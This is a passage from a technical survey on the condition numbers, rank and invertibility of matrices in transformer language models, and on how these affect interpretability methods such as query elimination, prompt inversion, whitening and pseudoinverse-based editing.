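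### Removing the query matrix

*KV-weights are all you need for skipless transformers* (Graef, 2024) uses a similar inverse to eliminate query weights. The method applies to transformers without normalisation or skip connections, the additions that maintain the residual stream. In such a network, the feed-forward block's output matrix directly precedes the attention matrices, so we can multiply it by W_Q and replace the query matrix with the identity. W_K and W_V then become W_Q⁻¹W_K and W_Q⁻¹W_V. Doing this and merging the attention output matrix into the next block would together remove 15 percent of the weights from a skipless version of Mistral-7B.

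Graef reports that, according to a check in the paper's accompanying code, all of Mistral-7B's square matrices are invertible. This is unsurprising given the measure-zero argument. The check doesn't cover the key and value matrices, which are 4,096 by 1,024, but the query elimination doesn't need their inverses. More importantly, an invertible matrix can still be badly conditioned. If W_Q had a κ of 10¹², W_Q⁻¹W_K could be useless in 16-bit arithmetic.

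Karbevski and Mijoski extend the idea to networks with skip connections, where the change affects more matrices. To eliminate one layer's query matrix in a network without normalisation, they multiply the token embeddings by W_Q, which puts the entire residual stream in a new basis. Every matrix that writes to the stream then gains a factor of W_Q, and every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding matrix, gains a factor of W_Q⁻¹.

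Karbevski and Mijoski briefly address the possibility that W_Q is nearly singular. They write that certain directions then contribute very little to the queries, and that replacing W_Q with the identity "restores these directions". This is a reasonable reply for a model trained from scratch with the identity in place of W_Q, because training it requires no matrix inversion. They trained such models with about 117 million parameters and got a validation loss of 2.944, the same as for a standard model with 124 million. When they used the saved parameters for larger feed-forward blocks, the loss fell to 2.929.

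The reply does not work for converting an existing model. A direction that hardly affects the queries may still matter for the keys and values, which are computed from the same input. After the conversion, that information must first pass through W_Q. Suppose W_Q shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves another unchanged. The new key and value matrices must magnify the first direction by 1,000 to compensate. If these directions don't line up with the vector's entries, storing the vector in bfloat16 can add an error along the shrunken direction of up to about 0.004 times the component along the unchanged one. The new matrices can magnify that error to about four times the unchanged component.

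Karbevski and Mijoski slightly overstate the result in a later version of the work, *WK, WV is (Linearly) All You Need*, where they state that a change of basis can turn every linear W_Q into the identity. This is true only when W_Q is invertible, because an invertible change of basis cannot raise a matrix's rank.

### A rewriting with reported condition numbers

Verma, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *VFold*, also fold a matrix and its inverse into a model's weights, but they report how well conditioned the matrix is. They want two adjacent layers to share one set of stored value vectors. For each head in the second layer, they choose an invertible matrix T that aligns the head's values with those of a head in the first layer. They replace W_V with W_V T and W_O with T⁻¹W_O, which leaves the product W_V W_O unchanged in exact arithmetic. The model can then store the average of the two layers'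 aligned values.

T comes from canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method for finding matching directions in two datasets. It has the form Σ₂^(−1/2) R Σ₁^(1/2), where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the uncentred covariance matrices of the two heads' values and R is a rotation. The condition number of T is therefore at most the square root of κ(Σ₁)κ(Σ₂), and T could be badly conditioned if the values hardly vary in some direction. Verma and colleagues add damping of 0.0001 to both covariance matrices, which limits how badly conditioned T can be.

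For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the condition number of T averaged 6.4 and never exceeded 42.1. The float32 inverse differed from the result of a second formula for T⁻¹ by about 0.0000014 on average. In bfloat16, folding changed the value-output products by 0.28 percent on average and 0.71 percent at most, well below the error of about 16 percent that worst-case theory allows at a condition number of 42. These figures cover only one of the paper's three models, but they show that T can be inverted accurately in that model, which a nonzero determinant alone does not guarantee.

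The comparison with *Slim attention* isn't entirely fair, because Verma and colleagues can choose T, whereas a model's W_K is fixed. They also work head by head, with much smaller matrices. When a method lets you choose the matrix, a rotation is safest, because its inverse is its transpose and can be computed without division. Verma and colleagues mention QuaRot and SpinQuant, two compression methods that fold rotations into a model's weights.

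### Proofs that whole models lose no information

The measure-zero argument can also apply to an entire model. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, is almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different final vectors at the last token. They assume a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length, real-analytic components, initial parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

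The proof uses the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts. This distance is a real-analytic function of the parameters θ, so it is either zero for every θ or zero only on a set of measure zero. One example of a θ that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the last tokens differ, we can switch off the attention and feed-forward blocks and give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can make an attention head attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy its token. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the union of their exceptional sets also has measure zero. By the argument about training, gradient descent almost surely avoids this union.

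The theorem concerns only the vectors that actual prompts produce, so it can hold even though parts of a transformer discard information. For example, LayerNorm gives essentially the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4). But prompts form a finite set, and it would take a coincidence for two of them to produce vectors that the model merges.

A computer, however, can represent only finitely many vectors. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts prompts of up to 1,024 tokens, so there are about 2^16,000 prompts of full length. Its final vector has 768 numbers. If the model stores each in 16 bits, the vector can take at most 2^12,288 values, so some prompts must share a final vector (a collision). For Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096 and accepts prompts of about 130,000 tokens, collisions are unavoidable even in float32 once prompts exceed roughly 7,700 tokens. These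 collisions don't contradict the theorem, which assumes real numbers with unlimited digits. They also don't mean that anyone will find a collision between two ordinary texts, because nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and computer code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none in any model or layer. The smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. They again found no collisions, among up to about 343 billion pairs per model.

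They also tested models after quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. The table shows the smallest distance between final-layer vectors, to two decimals, with weights at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 8.78 | 20.96 | 18.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 | 6.60 | 2.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.14 | 2.69 | 1.75 |

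Nikolaou and colleagues write that quantisation more than doubles the minimum distance. This holds for all three models at 8 bits, but only for Phi-4-mini at 4 bits. Llama's full-precision minimum in this test is also twice the 0.620 from the first test, so these minima aren't very stable. A larger distance doesn't mean that a quantised model preserves information better. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes, and may simply make its vectors longer or noisier.

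Quantising the weights also doesn't force the vectors onto a coarse grid. To test the effect of such a grid, Von Strauss ran Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts, then rounded the last-token vectors to 8 or 4 bits. There were no collisions in bfloat16 or at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

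This test rounded crudely, using a single scale for each layer, set by the largest entry in any of its vectors. With 4 bits, every entry smaller than a fifteenth of that maximum becomes zero, so a few very large entries can cause most of the others to be rounded to zero. Von Strauss acknowledges that separate scales for each coordinate could reduce the distortion. The collisions show that rounding can destroy injectivity, but the count of 1,713 depends heavily on the rounding method.

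Von Strauss also proves a counterpart to the distance theorem for matrices. A model's margin on a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their vectors. If every vector moves by less than half the margin, they all stay distinct, but moves of exactly half the margin can bring the closest pair together at their midpoint. Half the margin is therefore the size of the smallest change that can make two vectors equal, just as σ_min is the size of the smallest change that can make an invertible matrix singular.

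In practice, von Strauss estimates the margin by finding the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour and taking the 1st percentile of those distances. This is less sensitive to outliers than the minimum, but it ignores the closest pairs, which would collide first. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing models and layers, but they can't guarantee that a particular amount of rounding is safe. In a small GPT-2 that he trained from scratch, the ratio of the estimate to the average vector length stayed near 0.2 throughout training. This suggests that training doesn't steadily push prompts together, at least in a small model.

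### What injectivity offers an interpreter

Nikolaou and colleagues also used injectivity to build an algorithm, SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from a model's internal vectors. It needs the model's weights and the vectors at every token position in one layer. Working from the first position to the last, it runs the model on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds, compared with about 3,900 seconds when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

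SIPIT only runs the model forwards and compares the results with the observed vectors. It doesn't invert any matrix, so a large condition number cannot magnify its errors. It succeeds as long as the error in each observed vector is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate vectors. The theorem implies that the last vector alone almost surely identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work.

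Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as a sentence's tense, from a model's vectors. Their conclusion rules out one explanation for a failed probe, but information can be present and still be nearly unusable. Suppose a vector encodes two yes-or-no facts, a and b, as the single number a + 0.000000001b. The four combinations give four different numbers, so the encoding is injective. Yet rounding to bfloat16 would erase b whenever a is 1, and later layers could hardly make use of b.

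Cryptographic hash functions are a more extreme example. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, but a hash reveals nothing obvious about its input. Similarly, injectivity doesn't show that a linear probe can find a property in a model's vectors, or that the model uses that property. A successful probe wouldn't show that the model uses it either. To test that, researchers have to change the vector and observe the effect on the output.

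The injectivity of a whole model also doesn't imply that its components are invertible. The theorem covers models in which every head's value-output product is singular, because the residual stream carries information around the heads.

### Linear maps that hold for one input

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gives a different kind of exact result. For a given prompt, he finds a matrix for each input token such that multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's final vector. In float64, the relative error is below 10⁻¹³ for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

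The method works because many operations in recent models multiply the input by something that depends on the input. For example, RMSNorm divides a vector by a measure of its size, and attention multiplies value vectors by attention weights. Golden freezes these factors at the values they take for the given prompt. The remaining computation is linear, provided the model's layers add no constant offsets. Standard software can compute its matrices as derivatives, and Golden calls them the detached Jacobian.

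For example, we can write x² as x times x and freeze the first factor at 3 to get the linear map 3x. Both equal 9 at x = 3, but at x = 3.1 the map gives 9.3, while x² is 9.61. The map also has slope 3 at x = 3, while x² has slope 6. Golden states that the detached Jacobian is likewise accurate only at the input for which he computed it.

The tiny error confirms that the code has frozen the right factors and that the arithmetic is accurate. The check involves only a forward calculation, so it provides no evidence that anyone could recover the input from the output. It also isn't strong evidence for an interpretation, because many other matrices would pass it. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) sends x exactly to y, whatever the model does in between. Both matrices pass the check, but the detached Jacobian is more informative because it follows the model's own operations.

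Inverting these matrices would be risky. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 for Qwen 3 4B, so a single direction accounts for almost all of the effect. Llama 3.2 3B has a width of 3,072. For a matrix of that size with a stable rank of 1.06, κ must be at least 226, and is probably much larger, because the other 3,071 singular values are so small on average. A researcher could therefore use this matrix to reproduce the model's output to 13 digits and still recover the input inaccurately.

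## Measurements of rank and conditioning in trained transformers

Some matrices that interpretability methods use are singular in every model because of the architecture. For the rest, researchers have to measure the condition number κ, and published measurements cover only a few models and kinds of matrix.

### Matrices that are singular by design

A head's value-output product W_V W_O has rank at most d_h, which is 64 in GPT-2 small, so at least 704 of the product's 768 singular values are zero in that model. Researchers sometimes multiply this product by the embedding matrix on one side and the unembedding matrix on the other to see how attending to one token changes the score of each output token. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) notes that the same bound applies to this larger matrix. In GPT-2 small, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries but a rank of at most 64. The sum of the value-output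 products of all 12 heads in a layer can still have full rank, because 12 times 64 is 768.

The direction in which LayerNorm's outputs never vary depends on its learned factors. The layer outputs y_i = g_i z_i + b_i, where g and b are the learned factors and offsets and z is the centred and rescaled input vector, whose entries sum to zero. If no g_i is zero, the sum of (y_i − b_i)/g_i over all entries is zero for every input, so the outputs have no variance along the direction with entries 1/g_i. If some g_i is zero, the corresponding y_i is constant. The covariance of the outputs is singular in both cases.

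LayerNorm's centering leaves one direction with no variance in exact arithmetic, but float32 rounding errors produce a tiny amount. Whitening would magnify these errors by a factor of a million or more, giving them the same variance as every other direction. RMSNorm fixes a vector's length but imposes no linear constraint on its entries. For example, before the learned factors are applied, it can output any vector whose only nonzero entry is √d or −√d, and if all of these are equally likely, their covariance is the identity. Whitening code that works on Llama 2, which uses RMSNorm, can therefore fail on GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm.

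Softmax also discards information. It turns scores s_j into weights proportional to e^(s_j), so adding a constant to every score multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged. In each attention head, GPT-2 adds the same learned offset vector to every key, which changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount and so has no effect on the model's output. These offsets contain 9,216 parameters in GPT-2 small, so the Hessian of its training loss has at least 9,216 zero eigenvalues and can't be inverted to compute influence functions without damping.

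The derivative of softmax is the matrix Diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of output weights. It sends the vector of ones to p − p = 0, so it is always singular. *Spectral Conditioning of Attention Improves Transformer Performance* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) gives an upper bound on the condition number of an attention layer's derivatives with respect to its weights. One factor in the bound is the condition number of this singular matrix, which is infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing. Saratchandran and Lucey still plot the bound alongside measured values, which is possible only if their code leaves out the zero singular values or divides by rounding errors.

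A covariance matrix estimated from too few samples is also singular. Subtracting the mean makes n activation vectors sum to zero, so at most n − 1 are linearly independent. In a model of width 4,096, a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 tokens has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions. Collecting more samples than dimensions normally removes the singularity, but the estimate remains distorted. If the true covariance is the identity, an estimate from twice as many independent samples as dimensions has a κ of about 34, and one from ten times as many has a κ of about 3.7. Tokens from the same text are not independent, so the distortion is larger in practice.

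### What papers mean by effective rank

Researchers report effective rank more often than κ, and they use the term for several quantities. Nazari and Rusch use it for the stable rank. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, use it for the number of singular values needed to reach 99 percent of the matrix's energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values. Other definitions use entropy. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) divides each singular value by their sum to get shares p_i, and defines the effective rank as the exponential of −Σ p_i log p_i. If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, this gives k. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, apply the same formula to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. These are proportional to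 the squared singular values of the centred data, so the result generally differs.

The table applies these definitions to two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The first has one singular value of 100 and 999 singular values of 1. The second is the nearly singular example from the first section, with 999 singular values of 1 and one of 10^−9.

| Measure | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.1 | 999 |
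| Entropy, squared singular values | 2.5 | 999 |
| Entropy, singular values | 723 | 999 |
| 99 percent of energy | 891 | 990 |
| 90 percent of energy | 1 | 900 |
| Condition number κ | 100 | 10^9 |

The first matrix has an effective rank between 1 and 891, depending on the measure, but it is easy to invert accurately. For the second matrix, the other measures are as misleading as the stable rank.

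The choice of measure can reverse which of two matrices has the higher effective rank. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) compares the matrices of attention weights that GPT-2 computes for 1,024 tokens with artificial attention matrices built from the singular values of the scores. GPT-2's matrices have a lower median stable rank than the artificial ones (1.18 versus 27.51), but a higher median erank₁, another measure of effective rank (314.06 versus 95.12).

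A low stable rank does guarantee a large condition number. Suppose a matrix has n singular values, the largest is σ₁, and none is zero. The smallest is σ₁/κ, so each of the other n − 1 squared singular values is at least σ₁²/κ². Dividing the sum of squares by σ₁² shows that the stable rank s is at least 1 + (n − 1)/κ². If s is greater than 1, this rearranges to

κ ≥ √((n − 1)/(s − 1)).

Nazari and Rusch prove the slightly weaker bound κ ≥ √(n/s). For the first matrix in the table, the weaker bound gives 30, while the stronger one gives the actual κ of 100 because all the smaller singular values are equal. The stronger bound also gives the minimum κ of 226 for the Llama 3.2 3B matrix in the previous section. A 1,024-by-1,024 attention matrix with a stable rank of 1.18 must have a κ of at least 75. It still has an inverse in exact arithmetic because it is triangular with positive diagonal entries.

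### Query, key, value and output matrices

Manna and colleagues tracked the condition number, κ, of the full 768-by-768 query, key, value and output matrices in each layer of a small model during training. The model was a 12-layer version of Meta's OPT, trained on 100 million words with the AdamW optimiser and mixed 16-bit precision. In the first 10,000 steps, κ reached 100,000 to 1,000,000 in some layers. By step 15,000 it had settled at what they call low values, and no matrix's smallest singular value fell to zero.

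Manna and colleagues attribute the early spikes to the optimiser exploring a sharply curved part of the loss surface, but chance could explain many of them. A random 768-by-768 matrix has a κ above 100,000 about 1.5 percent of the time, and this model has 48 matrices of that size. If the weights were still essentially random, at least one matrix would have a roughly even chance of exceeding 100,000 at any given checkpoint. "Low" is also relative, since even 3,600, a typical κ for a random matrix of this size, would look low next to a million.

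The 99 percent energy rank fell from about 591 at the start to between 550 and 575 at the end. A large square random matrix of this width has a 99 percent energy rank of about 592, because the smallest 23 percent of its singular values hold only 1 percent of the energy. The starting value therefore doesn't indicate any structure in the weights, and training lowered this rank by only 3 to 7 percent. The run may be a poor guide to fully trained models, because the learning rate was set to rise for the first 32,000 steps and the last checkpoint came at step 30,800, before the rate reached its peak.

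*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) checked the rank of each head's query, key, value and output matrices in GPT-2 small with NumPy's *matrix_rank* function. Every matrix had numerical rank 64, the maximum, although the effective rank was noticeably lower in some heads. Full numerical rank is a weak result because, for float32 weights of this shape, NumPy's default tolerance only shows that the condition number κ is below about 11,000. A random matrix of the same shape has a κ below 2.

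The difference matters for Yamagiwa and colleagues' method, which measures how much the subspaces of two heads overlap. They chose it because the directions with the largest singular values dominate an older score based on products of the weight matrices. Their measure in effect replaces every singular value of a head's matrix with 1, so a direction that the head barely uses counts as much as its main one. Whitening carries the same risk. However, replacing W_Q with W_Q P for an invertible matrix P does not change the measure, so it avoids the arbitrariness of κ.

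Larger models have received more attention from researchers who compress them by discarding small singular values. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, studied Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion. In the best case, the fraction of parameters kept multiplied by the average stable rank had a correlation of 0.89 with the loss of accuracy, for attention layers. The best formula for plain truncation across all layer types had a correlation of only 0.28.

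Predicting a matrix's compressibility, even perfectly, does not show whether the matrix is safe to invert, because compression discards the smallest singular values and these are the ones an inverse magnifies most. An average over many matrices can also hide one that is nearly singular, and a single such matrix can cause a method that inverts a matrix in every layer to fail.

There appears to be no systematic survey of condition numbers for the weight matrices of current large models. Graef's check of Mistral-7B established only that its square matrices are invertible, and the condition numbers that Verma and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B describe matrices they constructed themselves. A survey would take fairly little computation, since an ordinary computer can find the singular values of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix in about a minute. It should use float64 and report the largest condition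 number in each model as well as the median.

### The unembedding matrix

The unembedding matrix has far more tokens than dimensions, so methods that reverse it need a pseudoinverse. In *Rethinking Weight Tying*, Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) use the pseudoinverse to assign each token a vector in the residual stream. They warn that recomputing it throughout training takes a lot of compute and can be "numerically brittle" at scale.

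They build a well-behaved inverse into the model by writing the embedding matrix as ZT⁻¹ and the unembedding matrix as TZᵀ, where the columns of Z are perpendicular unit vectors and T is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. Since ZᵀZ is the identity, the unembedding matrix times the embedding matrix is exactly the identity. Both matrices have the same condition number as T, which is easy to monitor because T is only as wide as the residual stream. In tests on models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this design made continued training of existing models more stable, but it sometimes reduced performance when models were trained from scratch.

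An ordinary unembedding matrix can have a large κ for a reason that has no effect on the model. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding vector shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can greatly change the singular values. Suppose each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has an independent random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions. The matrix then has a κ of about 1.3. Adding a fixed vector of length 1 to all of them raises κ to about 32 without changing any probability. Condition numbers of unembedding matrices are therefore comparable only if researchers first subtract the average token vector. Yamagiwa and colleagues subtract it before they use these vectors to interpret heads.

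### Effects of optimisers and regularisation

Training choices can strongly affect singular values. Ordinary weight decay multiplies a weight matrix by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which shrinks all its singular values by the same factor and leaves κ unchanged. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) instead subtracts approximately the same amount from every singular value, to make models easier to compress. In a Llama-style model with 257 million parameters, this reduced the average effective rank, computed from the entropy of the singular values, by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.10 percent. The average excludes the embedding and unembedding matrices, whose ranks hardly changed.

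This kind of decay tends to make inversion harder. If a matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.01, subtracting 0.009 from both raises κ from 100 to 991. Because a step can overshoot zero, small singular values need not settle at exactly zero, and the resulting matrix may be invertible in theory but extremely ill-conditioned. Andriianov and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that ordinary weight decay on two factors, such as a head's W_Q and W_K, pushes their product toward low rank. Ordinary decay can therefore affect the conditioning of the product even though it does not directly change the κ of either factor.

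Andriianov and colleagues prefer the entropy measure because it predicts how far they can compress a matrix. Truncating each matrix to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, while truncating further damaged it sharply. They point out that the stable rank can stay near 1 when one singular value dominates, even if the model uses many other directions. But Xu found that formulas containing the stable rank predicted compression damage better on average than those containing the entropy measure. The results may differ because the studies used different models and compression methods, and neither result concerns inversion.

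*Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (Zhong, Milsom and Murray, 2026) reports that many developers of frontier models now use Muon, a newer optimiser. Muon computes an update for a whole weight matrix and then sets the update's nonzero singular values to approximately 1. This limits how much a step can change the matrix's effect on any vector. Muon does not guarantee well-conditioned weights, because well-conditioned updates can add up to a singular matrix. For example, diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) both have a condition number of 1, but their sum, diag(2, 0), is singular.

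The experiments by Zhong and colleagues compare the accuracy of image classifiers, so they don't show whether Muon improves the conditioning of a language model's weights. Training with Muon also usually uses another optimiser, such as AdamW, for some parameters, so Muon's effect may differ between matrices. Until someone compares models that differ only in their optimiser, measurements of GPT-2 or OPT are weak evidence about models trained with Muon.

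Saratchandran and Lucey modify the model itself by adding 10 to each main-diagonal entry of every head's query, key and value matrices and keeping this addition fixed during training. Over five training runs of ViT-B, an image model, the average condition numbers were substantially lower than in the standard version. The addition lowers a matrix's condition number when it is much larger than the matrix's largest singular value, because the sum is then close to a multiple of the identity or, for a tall matrix, a multiple of the identity's first columns.

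However, the theorem meant to justify the addition is false as stated. Adding 10I to the matrix diag(−10, 1) satisfies the theorem's conditions, which implies that the condition number will fall below 10. But the sum is diag(0, 11), which is singular, so its condition number is infinite.

### Activations during and after training

Li and colleagues measured how activations change over pretraining, using public intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and computed the covariance of the last-token vectors in the final layer. The effective rank of this covariance collapsed while the learning rate was rising, then grew by a factor of two to three, and later shrank again. Intermediate layers showed the same pattern. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout, so it did not reflect these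 changes.

After pretraining, further training on example answers or human preferences raised the effective rank, while reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it. A linear map or whitening matrix that works for one checkpoint may therefore be less reliable for a later version of the same model.

Li and colleagues also found that the covariance eigenvalues roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to 1/i^α. If this held for every direction in a model of width 4,096, the covariance's κ would be 4,096^α, or about 4,000 for α = 1 and 17 million for α = 2. The second value is about the limit of float32 precision. They report that α rises in the last phase of pretraining, when the effective rank falls. This suggests that a finished model's activations are harder to whiten than those from mid-pretraining. However, the smallest eigenvalues matter most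 for inversion, and they may not follow the power law.

*Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) studies more recent large models, including Llama and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model family from OpenAI. It reports effective ranks of roughly 43 to 182 for hidden states with 2,880 or 4,096 dimensions. These ranks are only about 1 to 6 percent of the width, but they do not establish severe ill-conditioning. Even if they were stable ranks, the bound above would guarantee only that κ is at least 4 to 10, though the true value could be far larger.

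A low effective rank can also come from outlier dimensions, a few coordinates of the residual stream with much larger values than the rest. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the others with a standard deviation of 1. The covariance has a κ of 10,000, and the stable rank of the centred data is only 1.4, although no coordinate is redundant. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces κ to 1. In a real model the coordinates are correlated, so this rescaling would remove only part of the ill-conditioning, but comparing κ before and after shows how much comes from scale alone.

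Some outliers have large values that hardly change between tokens. Subtracting the mean removes most of their effect from a covariance matrix, but the effect remains in the Gram matrix of a least-squares fit unless the data are centred first. A paper that reports a spectrum of activations should therefore state whether the data were centred or rescaled.

The outputs of attention layers can occupy few dimensions even when the weight matrices have full rank. Wang and colleagues (2026), cited by Yamagiwa and colleagues, describe this low-dimensional structure as a challenge for sparse dictionary learning, which breaks activations into many simpler features. One likely cause is that some heads attend mostly to the first token of the text. Such a head writes nearly the same vector at every position, so its 64 dimensions contribute almost no variance. GPT-2's attention matrices have a stable rank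 of 1.18, which fits this explanation because a single direction accounts for about 85 percent of a typical matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

Linear attention summarises the preceding text in a fixed-size matrix, which the model multiplies by a query vector to retrieve information. Nazari and Rusch prove that this step can magnify a relative error in the query by a factor of up to the matrix's condition number. In a trained 370-million-parameter DeltaNet, which uses linear attention, they found that the matrix's singular values fall off in a long tail. They could often remove about half of the key and query dimensions from pretrained models with a modest loss in prediction quality. Many of these dimensions were therefore nearly redundant, and inverting the matrix to recover earlier inputs would be risky.

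Experiments on untrained networks are a poor substitute for measurements on trained ones. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) shows how skip connections and the placement of normalisation layers affect effective rank at initialisation, but training can change the result. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* reports an example from experiments that removed small singular values from the attention weights and measured the rank of the hidden states. The first result for a pretrained model was in the opposite direction to the result for an untrained eight-layer transformer.

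Computing every singular value can take too much compute for large models. *FishBack* (2026) studies a matrix that describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to changes in its activations. For GPT-2 small, the full set of 768 eigenvalues gives an effective rank of 17 percent of the width at layer 11 and 2.4 percent at layer 3. For models with 8 billion parameters, the paper uses an approximation that keeps only 50 of 4,096 directions. A condition number computed from such an approximation leaves out the smallest eigenvalues, which determine whether the full matrix is safe to invert.

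## Sensitivity studies of pseudoinverses and fitted linear maps

A large condition number means that an inverse may be inaccurate, but it doesn't show whether a study's conclusions depend on the inaccurate part. To find out, researchers can compute the inverse or the fit another way and see whether the results change. A few interpretability papers report such comparisons, and others publish enough numbers for a partial check.

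### Projecting weights into vocabulary space

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, interpret a transformer's weights by rewriting them in terms of vocabulary tokens. GPT-2 uses the same token vectors for its embedding and its unembedding. Let E be the matrix with these vectors as columns, which is 1,024 by 50,257 for GPT-2 medium. If x is a row vector from the residual stream, xE contains one score per token. Suppose E′ is a right inverse of E, meaning that EE′ is the identity. The dot product of x with another vector y is then

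xyᵀ = (xE)(E′yᵀ),

which is a sum over tokens. In the same way, a head's attention scores depend on E′W_QW_KᵀE′ᵀ, which has one entry for each pair of tokens. A right inverse exists whenever E has full rank, and the pseudoinverse E⁺ is the natural choice.

In practice, Dar and colleagues used the transpose Eᵀ instead of the pseudoinverse. The 50,257 scores were too many to read, so they looked only at the k largest, and the pseudoinverse does badly after this truncation. They drew 300 random vectors and compared the true dot products of all pairs with those computed from only 1,000 entries of each projection. The cosine similarity between the true and computed dot products, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudoinverse. The transpose also did better for k from 10 to 500, although the two methods performed similarly on vectors from the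 model's residual stream.

For much larger k, the pseudoinverse performs better, as it eventually must because it is exact when k covers the whole vocabulary. In GPT-2 large, its score jumped up and down as k increased, and Dar and colleagues could not explain why.

The singular values of E may explain why truncation hurts the pseudoinverse. Computing xE multiplies the component along each singular direction of E by its singular value σ, while computing E⁺yᵀ divides by σ. The largest entries of the two projections therefore tend to fall on different tokens, and truncation removes most of the terms that determine their product. With the transpose, both projections give the most weight to the same directions. The transpose and the pseudoinverse agree up to a constant only if E's condition number κ is 1. Otherwise, the relative weight they give to two directions can differ by a factor of up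 to κ².

Using the transpose also has a drawback. EEᵀ is not the identity, so the token-pair scores no longer reproduce the head's attention scores. Dar and colleagues give a second justification that needs no inverse, which is that placing two token vectors on either side of a head's matrix measures how strongly the head connects those tokens. This is a better basis for the method because it doesn't require treating an approximation as an exact rewriting.

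They did use the pseudoinverse to connect two models. They ran film reviews through GPT-2 medium up to a chosen layer, converted the resulting vectors with E_A E_B⁺, and fed them into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify reviews. Three of 11 runs reached about 70 percent accuracy when the vectors came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium, while the rest did not clearly beat the 50 percent expected from guessing. Fine-tuning changed only those three layers, so the conversion matrix should have been the same in every run. Errors in the pseudoinverse may have lowered all the scores, but they don't explain why only some runs worked.

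### Inverting the map for a relation

Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, 2023) approximate how a model looks up a fact. For a relation such as "plays the instrument", they use Jacobians, which are matrices of first derivatives, to build a map o = Ws + b from the subject's vector s to the object's vector o. Given the vector for Miles Davis, the map should produce the vector for "trumpet". Across all types of relation, it matched the model's answers better than the other linear approximations they tried, and it predicted them well for most relations but not all. For the relation between companies and their CEOs, no linear method matched the model more than 6 percent of the time, although the model, GPT-J, correctly named 69 CEOs.

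Editing a fact requires reversing the map. If o′ is the vector for a different instrument, the edit needs a change Δs for which WΔs is close to o′ − o. Inverting W fully would magnify the components of o′ − o along the directions with the smallest singular values, so the method uses a low-rank pseudoinverse, which inverts only the largest singular values and ignores the rest.

The choice of rank can greatly change the edit. Suppose W has singular values of 1, 0.1 and 0.001, and the components of o′ − o along the corresponding output directions are 3, 1 and 0.1.

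| Rank | Length of Δs | Length of the remaining mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 0 |

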